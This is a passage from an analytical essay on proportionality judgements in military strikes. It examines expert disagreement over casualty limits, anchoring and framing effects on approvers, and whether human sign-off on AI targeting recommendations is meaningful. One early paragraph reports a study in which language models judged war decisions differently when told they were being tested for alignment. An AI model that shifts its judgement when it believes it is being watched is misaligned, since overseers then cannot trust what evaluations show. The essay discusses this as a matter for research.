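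The law does not require officers to agree on a single number. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, writes that the law clearly favors flexibility over uniform answers. *Reframing the Proportionality Principle* quotes Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, explaining that a court asks only whether a reasonable military commander could have made the decision. Two commanders can therefore reach different verdicts on the same strike and both act lawfully. This weakens the case for treating all disagreement as error, but some answers in a range as wide as 0 to 200 must surely be unreasonable.

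The case for software also assumes that software is consistent, which depends on the kind of software. A fixed formula gives the same answer for the same inputs, but language models may be less consistent. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated how willing they were to order a war, given its costs and chances of success. The models judged differently when one added sentence told them that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Starting a war is a different question from approving a strike, but a commander would want to know that such a sentence could affect a model's judgment.

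Developers can run tests like this without agreeing on a correct limit. They can check whether a program becomes less willing to recommend a strike as expected deaths rise, and whether irrelevant wording changes its answer. These checks correspond to the second and third criteria in the 2020 study. The first is harder to apply. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) includes tolerance for civilian harm in a benchmark for language models, but developers cannot call a score too high or too low without a human standard to compare it with.

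Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, drew a different lesson from the 2020 results. He argued that since experts cannot agree on the number, armies should concentrate on the process before an attack and on investigating the harm to civilians afterwards. This advice is sound but incomplete. Outsiders can check whether an army follows it, but someone must still decide whether four casualties are too many.

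### Relying on the commander's character

R. Scott Adams describes how that decision is made in practice. The staff present the target's value and the collateral damage estimate. The lawyer repeats the rule, which the commander already knows, and everyone falls silent while the commander decides.

*In Bello Proportionality* (De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022), written by three of the researchers from the 2020 study, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character instead of rules or totals of benefit and harm. An army that took this view would focus less on whether a strike stayed under a numerical limit and more on whether the commander had shown courage, restraint and real concern for the civilians.

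The proposal fits parts of the existing law. The Red Cross commentary already relies on commanders' good faith, and a commander who cares about civilians is more likely to look for another way when the estimate is 4 and the cut-off is 5. The proposal also addresses the worry that commanders will treat numerical limits as a licence to kill up to the limit.

The main weakness of relying on good character is that it does not determine the number. Two brave and humane officers could still answer 3 and 20, and nothing in the 2016 experiment suggests that the doves were better or worse people than the hawks. Anyone who says that the virtuous officer would choose 3 still needs a reason for preferring 3, which is what was in dispute originally.

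Character is also hard for outsiders to check. An investigator can compare a strike with the orders and the information available, but has much less evidence of whether the commander felt proper concern. Civilians need protection under mediocre commanders as well as good ones, and a tired or frightened officer may act out of character.

Supporters can reply that armies already train character and that it matters in modern war. *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025) defends martial virtues even where technology keeps soldiers far from danger, and cites the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. This is a good reason to keep training officers in virtue, but it doesn't tell a programmer what value to use for k. The colonel's good character can affect the evening strike only if the colonel spends some of the ten minutes weighing the strike, instead of just checking that 4 is less than 5.

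## Anchoring: how a number seen first moves the judgement that follows

Even a colonel who spends all ten minutes weighing the strike starts with the numbers on the screen. The casualty estimate for this evening is 4, the cut-off value is 5, and the software estimates a 90 per cent chance of success. In many experiments on anchoring, people's numerical judgements have shifted towards a number they had just seen, called the anchor, even when it was irrelevant to the question.

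### Where updating ends and anchoring begins

Some of the shift is reasonable, and anchoring is only the part that the information in the number does not justify. Suppose the colonel expects about ten casualties, then sees that the software, after a week of drone surveillance, predicts four. If such estimates have a good record, the colonel should now expect fewer casualties.

The estimate contains no information about how many casualties would be excessive. An officer who thinks that destroying the three launchers could justify at most 7 casualties should keep that limit whether the screen shows 4 or 20, although the verdict on the strike should depend on the estimate. An officer who sees 20 may also infer that the staff would propose such a strike only if the target mattered a great deal. That inference about military advantage may be sensible, so participants in a fair test should all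 be given the same information about the advantage.

The simplest way to rule out reasonable updating is to use a random number. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes a 1974 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used a wheel of fortune that showed either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an exact estimate. People who had seen 65 gave higher estimates than people who had seen 10.

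### The anchoring index

Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced a measure of this effect in 1995, and researchers still use it, for example in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026). It compares a group that saw a high anchor with a group that saw a low one:

anchoring index = (median answer of high group − median answer of low group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group of officers sees a casualty estimate of 4 and another sees 20, and both state the most casualties they could accept for the same target. If the median answers are 6 and 12, the index is (12 − 6) / (20 − 4), or 0.375. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors.

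A real experiment gives a similar value. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe judges who considered a demand of either 34 or 12 months in prison for an identical crime. The demand came from a computer science student rather than a real prosecutor. The judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, so the index is roughly 8 / 22, or 0.36, if the medians differed by about that much.

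### Why it might happen

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move away from it, and stop at the first answer that seems acceptable. An officer who would find any limit between 6 and 12 defensible will settle on 6 if the anchor is 4, and on 12 if the anchor is 20.

A later explanation of anchoring is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. To consider whether 20 casualties might be acceptable, an officer thinks of reasons why they might be, such as the rockets' strike on a town last week. Those reasons are then easier to remember when the officer has to choose a number. An officer who starts by considering 4 casualties might think first of the families living upstairs.

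Englich, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler looked for this effect in lawyers. The lawyers threw dice to produce a prosecutor's demand, then sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory ones as fast as they could. According to Englich, those whose dice gave a high demand recognised the incriminating words much faster than those whose dice gave a low one.

Neither explanation is well established. If people adjust away from the anchor but stop too early, those with less time should stay closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues could not confirm this in four studies with 898 participants, reported in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025). They also cite Harris and colleagues (2019), who report failures to replicate a key result of the selective recall theory.

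Two of the four studies replaced the usual numerical answer with a visual scale or a choice between two options, and in those two anchoring disappeared. An officer approving a strike also chooses between two options, yes and no. Anchors may therefore affect the limit officers state more than the strikes they approve, although these studies did not involve moral decisions.

### Judges, dice and prison sentences

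Sentencing is a useful comparison because judges choose from a legal range without a formula, and their choice reflects their values as well as their reading of the facts. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals realistic case files and an irrelevant number.

In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told it was random. Because some might not have believed this, the researchers had junior lawyers produce the demand themselves with a pair of dice loaded to give the same two values. Those who had thrown the high number still gave longer sentences, although 79 per cent of the junior lawyers said afterwards that the demand was not relevant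 to their decision.

| Source of the number | Anchors | Participants | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist's question | 1 or 3 years | 42 | 0.83 |
| A demand described as random | 3 or 9 months | 39 | 0.71 |
| Dice thrown by the participant | 3 or 9 months | 52 | 0.80 |

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen person from the high group would give a longer sentence than a randomly chosen person from the low group about 71 per cent of the time. These effects are large, but they come from small samples, which often exaggerate the size of an effect.

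*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants, including the dice experiments. The average effect of a high anchor compared with a low one was 0.91, or 0.62 after correcting for the likelihood that studies with weak results went unpublished. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pooled 2,601 results from many fields, also found a large average effect of 0.825, but reported that the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random. The dice results are therefore unusually strong for experiments with random anchors.

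There is also some doubt about how strongly anchors move values. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of whether an arbitrary number changes what people will pay for something or accept in exchange for it. They noted that the early studies found strong effects and later ones found weaker and less consistent effects. A limit on civilian casualties is a value too, so an index of 0.36 from a courtroom experiment may overstate the effect in a targeting cell.

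Another of the German experiments suggests that a second person may not correct the influence of the first number. Defence lawyers read a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded a sentence of either 12 or 34 months, then recommended a sentence themselves. Those who saw the higher demand recommended longer sentences, although none said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor. Other legal professionals later acted as judges and saw both recommendations. The prosecutor's demand influenced them mostly through its effect on the defence lawyer's recommendation. A military lawyer who reads the casualty estimate before advising the commander could pass on its influence in the same way.

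Software may also be susceptible to anchoring. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) repeated the dice test on an AI decision model called Jev, telling it the sum of two dice before a shoplifting case. Jev's answers differed in the same direction as the lawyers' had. A system that reads the cut-off value before drafting a recommendation might therefore be anchored before the approver is. However, the results of such tests depend heavily on how researchers set them up. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test on nine language models to show how design choices can lead to different conclusions.

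### Experiments with AI advice

Recent experiments on AI advice usually measure how far people move from their own first answer towards the machine's. If an analyst first estimates 10, the software gives 4 and the analyst settles on 7, the advice has a weight of (7 − 10) / (4 − 10), or 0.5.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI prediction beside them. In their final answers, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. With a ten-second countdown, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

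Rosbach and colleagues call this moderate anchoring, but much of it may have been sensible. They note that giving about half the weight to independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, and the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they did not. The study also had no group that judged the images twice without the AI. An expert who ignored the AI but looked more carefully the second time would also have moved towards its prediction whenever the prediction was right. The experts also moved towards poor predictions, though by less, which is better evidence of anchoring.

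Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold, and 38 of those switches were wrong. The split between 38 wrong switches and 29 right ones could easily be chance. But it shows that advice can improve the average estimate without improving decisions near a cut-off, which is relevant to any method with a threshold.

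It is not clear that a number has more influence because it comes from a machine. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI system, and 0.55 to a personal AI and to a human expert. The 95 per cent intervals were wide, at 0.42 to 0.79 for the company's system and 0.37 to 0.71 for the human expert, so the true weights may be the same.

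In a military setting, the machine may even have less influence. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports an experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The gap was widest when collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) appears to be the full account. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system. This is unusually realistic evidence about whom soldiers trust, but it only compares sources. An officer who distrusts a machine's estimate of 20 might still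 be anchored by it, just as the lawyers were by dice they considered irrelevant.

### Three anchors in a strike proposal

*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on computational models could displace judgement in context and make civilian harm seem normal. Anchoring is one way this could happen, and it would work differently for each number an approver sees.

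The casualty estimate is in the same unit as the limit the approver has to set, so it could easily affect that limit. But some arithmetic suggests that this alone would rarely reverse a decision. Suppose an officer who has seen no numbers would accept at most 7.2 casualties, and that an anchor changes the limit as follows:

new limit = 0.625 × own limit + 0.375 × anchor

This gives the limits of 6 and 12 from the earlier example. If the estimate is 10, the new limit is 8.25, and the officer still refuses the strike. Under this formula, the new limit always lies between the officer's own limit and the estimate, so seeing the estimate can make the strike look less excessive but cannot move the limit past the estimate.

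An outdated estimate is more dangerous. Suppose the software first predicts 20 casualties, and the planners switch to a smaller bomb that lowers the estimate to 10. If the first figure raised the officer's limit to 12 and the limit stays there, the officer will approve a strike they would otherwise have rejected. The first estimate can also make the officer's own forecast too low. For example, an officer who learns that relatives have arrived for a festival may raise the expected number of casualties too little.

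The cut-off value can cause the same error, because it too is a number of casualties and usually differs from the estimate. In the formula, a cut-off of 20 raises the officer's limit to 12, while a cut-off of 5 lowers it to about 6.4. Lower cut-offs would thus make officers stricter, which could partly explain why Chris Woods of Airwars saw less harm to civilians when cut-offs were lower.

Courts offer a close parallel. Some legislatures cap the damages a jury may award, and Englich notes that these caps can increase awards, apparently because jurors take the maximum as a guide. Bystranowski and colleagues found an average effect of 0.99 for caps compared with no number, but this is based on only five comparisons and has a plausible range of 0.11 to 1.87.

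The machine's score, such as the 90 per cent chance of success, is in a different unit from the casualty limit. Anchors have less effect on judgements about a different quantity. For example, a number for the height of the Brandenburg Gate influences guesses about its width less than guesses about its height. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* likewise reports reduced or absent effects for anchors from another dimension. A score of 90 will therefore probably not raise the colonel's casualty limit directly. But it could make the colonel too confident that the launchers are still in the workshop, or lead the colonel to overestimate the value of hitting them, and either mistake would make more casualties seem acceptable.

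### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a machine's casualty estimate changes what officers consider excessive. The 2020 survey of academics and officers comes close, but it did not test software. The Israeli experiments used a realistic system but varied the source of the information instead of the number.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Officers and military lawyers, divided into five groups, would all read the same target file, with the same description of the military advantage. One group would see no casualty estimate. Each of the others would see an estimate of either 4 or 20, from either software or a staff officer. Everyone would then state the highest number of expected casualties that would not be excessive. They would also rate the military advantage, to check whether the estimate had changed their view of the target.

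The researchers would then tell the four groups that their estimate was for the wrong building. All five groups would learn that the correct figure was 10, say how many casualties they now expected, and approve or refuse the strike.

If the median limits were the same after officers saw 4 and 20, anchoring would be a minor worry here. If the limits differed by the same amount whether the number came from software or a staff officer, the problem would be showing any number first, and replacing the machine with a person would not help. If the limits differed but approvals did not, the bias would affect the limits officers state more than their approvals, as the two-option study by Röseler and colleagues might lead us to expect.

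Researchers would need about 100 people in each group, or 500 in total, to detect an effect of 0.4 reliably, which is a quarter of the number who took part in the Israeli experiments. They would also need to test the scenarios beforehand, and could use *Split-Second Decisions*, a study of AI assistance and time pressure, as a model. In that study, five expert officers rated 128 situations that varied in the importance of the target, the number of civilians at risk and the danger to allied troops.

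### What might protect an approver

Armies would most naturally rely on experience to protect against anchoring, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In the pooled legal studies, the effect was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for lay people, a difference that could be due to chance. Englich found that experienced judges were as biased as inexperienced ones but more certain of their sentences. Among the pathologists, however, those with more experience relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, or 0.18 between those with under 5 years and those with over 15, though only two of the 28 had under 5 years.

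Professionals often reject a machine's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how much the tool influenced them, because they might have made many of the same decisions without it.

Accountability could help if officers who expect to justify a decision think harder about it. The nearest evidence concerns rewards for accuracy. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that anchoring was weaker or absent when participants had such incentives, which contradicts an older finding, cited by Englich, that motivation made no difference. The newer analysis deserves more weight because it covers far more studies. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to suspend judgement,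 and that higher stakes did not detectably change this. Rewards for accuracy also require an answer that someone can check, and a casualty limit has no such answer. Having to explain a decision to a superior might work differently, or it might lead officers to cite what the screen showed.

The third possible protection is to form one's own view before seeing the machine's. This does not fully protect people, since the pathologists and the forecasters both gave their own answers first and still put substantial weight on the advice. But order does seem to matter. When Englich and a colleague let the defence speak first in the shoplifting case and demand one month, the prosecutor's number no longer had a detectable effect. In a related experiment, the strength of the defence's arguments did not affect the sentences, even though participants could tell strong arguments from weak ones. An early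 number may therefore protect an approver better than a good argument that comes later.

For casualty forecasts, it may be best for the human and the AI to judge separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. That method works only for questions of fact, but a commander can still write down a limit on acceptable harm before seeing the estimate. If the colonel had written 3 and the estimate was 4, the colonel could still approve the strike, but would have to explain why a fourth casualty had become acceptable.

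## Framing: how the form of a recommendation changes what is approved

Writing down a limit in advance protects the colonel only against the influence of the numbers. A designer also chose the screen's wording, list of options and button. Framing is the effect that different presentations of the same facts and options have on a choice. In a 1981 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Most people preferred to save 200 for certain when the results were described as lives saved, but preferred to gamble on saving everyone when the same results were described as deaths.

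Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, contrasts framing effects with priming, the supposed power of barely noticeable cues to influence behaviour. Psychologists once grouped the two together, but priming has since fared much worse.

Unlike anchoring, framing does not need a number, and it is harder to separate from new information. A useful test is whether a reader could work out each version of the recommendation from the other. "Four of the 40 residents will be hurt" and "36 of the 40 residents will be unharmed" pass this test, so anyone who approves one and refuses the other is responding to the frame. If one version contains an extra fact, a different decision may be reasonable.

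### One strike on several screens

Suppose an armed group has hidden a mortar in a garage beside a block of flats, and the cut-off value is 5. A strike tonight has a 90 per cent chance of causing one casualty and a 10 per cent chance of bringing down part of the block and causing 21. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3. At dawn the group will probably drive the mortar to an empty quarry, where a strike would endanger nobody, but there is a 30 per cent chance of losing track of it on the way.

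| One screen | Another screen | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "Collateral damage: low" | "3 expected casualties" | The number behind the label |
| "Recommended: strike tonight" | "Strike tonight, wait for dawn, or do not strike" | The alternatives that the colonel sees |
| "3 expected casualties" | "Probably 1, with a 1 in 10 chance of 21" | The risk of a collapse |
| The strike proceeds in five minutes unless the colonel stops it | The strike proceeds only if the colonel approves it | What happens if the colonel does nothing |

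Only the last row shows framing in the strict sense, because the colonel has the same facts and the same two choices either way. In the first and third rows, the colonel gets additional information. The second is a mixed case, since the colonel could have thought of waiting without help.

When a recommendation uses a label instead of a number, readers have to guess the number. Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe how the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Among themselves they put its chance of success at about 30 per cent, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

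Numbers can also make people more cautious. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering more information. An estimate of "3 expected casualties" might therefore lead to fewer approvals than "low". But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate.

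An average hides the spread of outcomes. A colonel who sees only the average of 3 has no reason to ask whether the block might collapse, but would probably ask at once on seeing that the figure could be 21. If each strike has a 10 per cent chance of causing a collapse, the chance of at least one collapse in ten such strikes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Showing the range would help only if officers can use it. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found flaws in how 1,894 national security officials judged uncertainty, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

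A single recommendation prompts the colonel to ask whether tonight's strike is acceptable, while a menu prompts a comparison with the alternatives. The strike could be acceptable on its own but worse than waiting, since the colonel could probably destroy the same mortar later without hurting anyone. A menu can also mislead if its designers include an option nobody would seriously consider. For example, adding a larger bomb with 12 expected casualties might make tonight's strike, with 3, look restrained.

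Defaults matter partly because people tend to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich discuss this tendency, called status quo bias, in *Gains Losses and Judges*, an article on framing in the courts. A default also determines what happens to proposals that nobody reviews. If interruptions cause the colonel to miss 10 of 200 proposals, a default of striking sends ahead 10 attacks that nobody has weighed, while a default of holding back lets 10 proposals lapse. A lapsed proposal may cost the colonel's own side lives. But the proportionality rule requires a judgement before an attack, and a default of striking allows attacks without one.

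### The bystander nobody has identified

A system also has to describe people it cannot identify. *What I don't know can hurt you*, by Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, reports five experiments with 2,204 participants on how the public judges such cases. In the first, 464 Americans read about a US pilot in Iraq who could fire a missile at a farmhouse. The missile would kill an Islamic State operative who made chemical weapons and one other person, whose identity the researchers varied.

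When the second person was an innocent civilian, 24.2 per cent of participants said the pilot should fire, compared with 77.9 per cent when it was another Islamic State soldier. When participants knew nothing about the person, 58.5 per cent said the pilot should fire, more than twice the figure for the civilian. They also rated the unidentified person as more deserving of death than a farmer who had profited from the Islamic State takeover. A 2020 repeat with 271 Americans produced similar results.

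This is not a pure framing effect, because an unidentified person might be a fighter. But if support rises in proportion to the chance that the bystander is a fighter, 58.5 per cent support corresponds to a chance of (58.5 − 24.2) / (77.9 − 24.2), or about 64 per cent. Nothing in the story justified that figure, and the law requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian.

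Military training teaches that presumption, so officers might do better than the public. British participants endorsed the bombing less often than Americans, which Danielson and colleagues attribute to weaker support for total war, the view that there should be no distinction between civilian and military targets. The response to an unidentified bystander therefore varies between countries, and an army could try to change it.

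A designer might choose between "1 unidentified adult" and "1 adult, presumed civilian". An officer who applies the law should treat the two alike. The experiments did not compare these wordings, but they give a reason to expect more approvals with the first.

### Winning, losing and willingness to attack

The background to a recommendation may also affect the decision. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, predicts that people take more risks when they see themselves as losing. Roblyer (2009) tested this on military decisions in *When Do Their Casualties Count?* In his first experiment, 187 US officers and defence civilians at Air Force colleges read about a proposed airstrike in an invented country. Versions of the scenario differed in the target (two low-level insurgents or a meeting of deputy commanders), the number of civilians the strike would probably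 kill (5 or 30), and whether the introduction described the war as going well or badly.

Support for the strike fell from 72 per cent of participants when 5 civilians were at risk to 54 per cent when 30 were. Whether the participants' side was winning made no detectable difference overall, but it did in the hardest case, where the deputy commanders were the target and 30 civilians were at risk. In that case, 75 per cent supported the strike when their side was losing and 54 per cent when it was winning.

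Roblyer had predicted this difference, which makes it more credible. However, only about 56 people read those two versions, and when he measured how strongly they supported the strike rather than whether they answered yes or no, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

He also asked people which way they were leaning as they read, on a scale from −100 to 100. Just after the introduction, the average was 64 for those on the losing side and 27 for those on the winning side. Once they learned what the target was, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. A good briefing may therefore weaken a frame, except where the facts strongly support both choices.

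The two introductions also contained different facts. In the winning version, the insurgents had lost their supply line and US casualties had fallen. An army in trouble might gain more by killing enemy commanders, so some of the difference could be a sensible response to those facts.

The same problem affects Roblyer's study of the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians from September 2000 to December 2006. He used the deadliness and location of Palestinian attacks to infer how the conflict looked to Israeli leaders, and found that Israeli operations followed the pattern he expected. But deadlier attacks also increase the threat and the desire for revenge, either of which could produce the same pattern even if framing had no effect.

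### Judges who hardly noticed the wording

In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, van Aaken and Sarel (2022) tested whether framing changes legal judgements of proportionality. They gave administrative judges, law students and students of other subjects cases that differed only in whether the wording favoured upholding a challenged government measure or striking it down. The wording influenced students of other subjects most and law students less. The 2022 abstract reports only weak bias among the judges, and a revised abstract from 2025 describes their susceptibility as minimal.

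This suggests that expertise may protect against framing, but the protection seems to depend on the task, since the same judges were susceptible to other behavioural effects in decisions unrelated to proportionality. Rachlinski and Wistrich found framing effects among judges. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they describe a contract case in which judges treated a mistake differently depending on whether it cost the buyer or the seller money, although the loss was the same. They suggest that judges imagine the parties in opposite positions and ask whether the result would change.

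It is uncertain whether van Aaken and Sarel's result carries over to commanders. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel 2022) surveys experiments on judges and asks how court safeguards affect them. In a real trial, each side can attack the other's framing, and the judge often has to give written reasons. By contrast, the colonel has ten minutes and hears from one staff, and nobody represents the families in the flats.

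On the other hand, the judges in the experiment worked from written cases, without rival lawyers in the room, so their resistance must have come mostly from training or habit, which an army could try to build. In a court's proportionality test, a judge also answers a fixed series of questions, which may leave less room for wording to matter. Military lawyers learn a sequence too, in which precautions come before the weighing. Repeating the experiment with officers under a time limit would be more informative than any argument by analogy.

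Van Aaken and Sarel also tested only wording, so their result gives little reassurance about menus, defaults or missing information. For example, a judge who isn't swayed by loaded wording still cannot consider an option that nobody has mentioned.

### When only one factor has a number

Putting a number on one factor may change how much it counts against the others. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested this with 2,140 members of the US public. Some considered criminal defendants, who might miss their trial or commit a crime if released. Others considered applicants for government home-improvement loans, who might not repay. Reducing risk competed with defendants' liberty in the first setting and with support for people on low incomes in the second.

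About half the participants saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk, without any recommendation. This estimate could change how high people thought the risk was, or how much a given risk mattered to them. To separate these effects, Green and Chen asked some participants to estimate the risk and others to make the decision, then compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk.

In the loan cases, the score made people's estimates more accurate and reduced the average perceived risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. According to Green and Chen's simulations, this should have reduced refusals from about 22 to 15 per cent, but they rose slightly, to about 23 per cent. Participants who saw the score were less willing to accept the same perceived risk. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent, the chance of refusal was 8.7 per cent without the score and 18.8 per cent with it.

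In the court cases, the score made people respond more sharply to differences in risk. They became less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent and more likely to detain one with a perceived risk of 60 per cent. In the simulations, this change reduced detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points. The participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

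A weakness of the study is that it did not ask the decision-makers how risky they thought each case was. Asking would have drawn attention to risk, so Green and Chen used the average estimate from the other group, whose members could earn a bonus for accuracy and may have followed the score more closely. If so, the decision-makers saw more risk than the analysis assumed, and part of their apparent caution about loans reflected a higher estimate of risk.

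The result still suggests how a quantified factor might reduce the weight people give to an unquantified one. A number is easy to remember, compare and defend to a superior. The colonel's screen for the rocket launchers gives a casualty estimate of 4 for this evening but no figure for the 4,000 people who may lose their water. Suppose the colonel values destroying the launchers at 40 points, each casualty at 5 and the loss of water at 25. The harm totals 4 × 5 + 25 = 45 points, so the colonel refuses. If the colonel instead counts the loss of water as only 15 because the screen gives no number for it, the total falls to 35 and the colonel approves.

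Crowding out need not favour the attack. If seeing the casualty estimate also led the colonel to count each casualty as 7 points instead of 5, the harm would be 28 + 15 = 43, and the colonel would refuse again. But the screen also displays a 90 per cent chance of success, which could draw attention to the military gain. Without an experiment on strike decisions, nobody can say which number would have more influence.

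A later study in a real workplace found much less influence. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would later remove the child from home. Among 207 reports, the researchers identified only two where caseworkers changed their decision because of a high score.

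The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on past records and left out context. They kept using the contextual knowledge that critics fear a number will displace. The wider trial also found a modest effect.

These findings limit how far Green and Chen's results generalise, but they do not directly contradict them. Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, so the two changes are a larger share of the relevant cases than two out of 207. Transcripts also record only what people say, so they could miss a change in weighting that people don't notice, as Green and Chen's participants apparently didn't. The caseworkers also discussed each report as a team, so a colleague could bring up what the score left out, which is less likely to happen when an officer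 decides alone.

### Who sets the structure of the choice

Taylor Woodcock, the lawyer who judged AI unfit for proportionality assessments, also argues more broadly that decision support systems affect a commander's legal reasoning. According to the Asser Institute, she thinks software recommendations can influence a commander's autonomy even when the software cannot attack. Her argument also applies to systems that only supply information.

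Under the law, the commander is supposed to work out what matters in each attack. But before the commander looks at the screen, the system has sorted people and buildings into categories, selected some facts and, in many cases, listed the possible actions, and the commander then reasons within that structure. Because machine learning finds correlations and often produces results without explanations, the commander may be unable to tell whether a fact is missing because it is irrelevant or because the system has no way to represent it. The colonel could conscientiously weigh casualties against launchers without ever considering the water pumps.

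Staff officers have always chosen what commanders see. They summarise, leave things out and sometimes argue for the option they prefer, and Woodcock's argument does not show that software is worse on average. But a commander can ask a staff officer why the briefing left out the transformer, and may get a useful answer. An error in a shared system, like one in a shared casualty limit, also recurs in every headquarters that uses it. Woodcock bases her case on legal reasoning about what the judgement requires, and Green and Chen's experiments come closest to measuring the effect she describes.

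Software cannot present the facts with complete neutrality and leave the values to the commander, as defenders of these systems may propose. It can come close with some wordings, for example by stating both that 4 of 40 residents will probably be hurt and that 36 will not. But it cannot have two defaults, because only one thing can happen if the colonel does nothing. It also has to put one option first, and it has to leave some facts out because a colonel with ten minutes cannot read the whole intelligence file.

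The choice of frame can be deliberate. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Framing*, observes that policymakers treat framing effects as irrationality that needs correcting, but also use them as an effective way to influence behaviour. A force that wanted more strikes could get them by changing a default, without altering the casualty estimates or the rules of engagement.

Developers can at least test whether a particular choice of wording affects approvals. They could show 400 officers the same proposals, with half the officers seeing one wording and half the other. If both groups approved about 50 per cent, the wording would hardly matter. If one group approved 60 per cent and the other 40, it would matter a great deal, but developers could not tell from the test which group was right.

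The law can sometimes guide these choices. Its presumption of civilian status favours "presumed civilian" over "unidentified", and its duty to minimise harm is a reason to list the dawn strike on the mortar. Like the law itself, these choices are not neutral between the attacker and the civilians. The law has no rule about averages and ranges, but unlikely harm also counts, and a colonel who sees only "3 expected casualties" does not know that the block of flats might collapse.

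## When approval is a decision and when it is a formality

Even a complete and fairly worded screen helps only if the approver uses it. The colonel could study the options for ten minutes or press the button at once, and the record of the strike might look the same. Armies and their suppliers often answer worries about military AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. How reassuring this is depends on what that person is able to do.

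### What an approver needs

Approval is the approver's own judgement only if they have enough time, some information from outside the recommendation, an understanding of the assumptions behind it, a real option to refuse, and responsibility for the result. Hudson (2026) similarly argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that someone who sees only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising meaningful independent judgement. But each of the five conditions is harder to define than it sounds.

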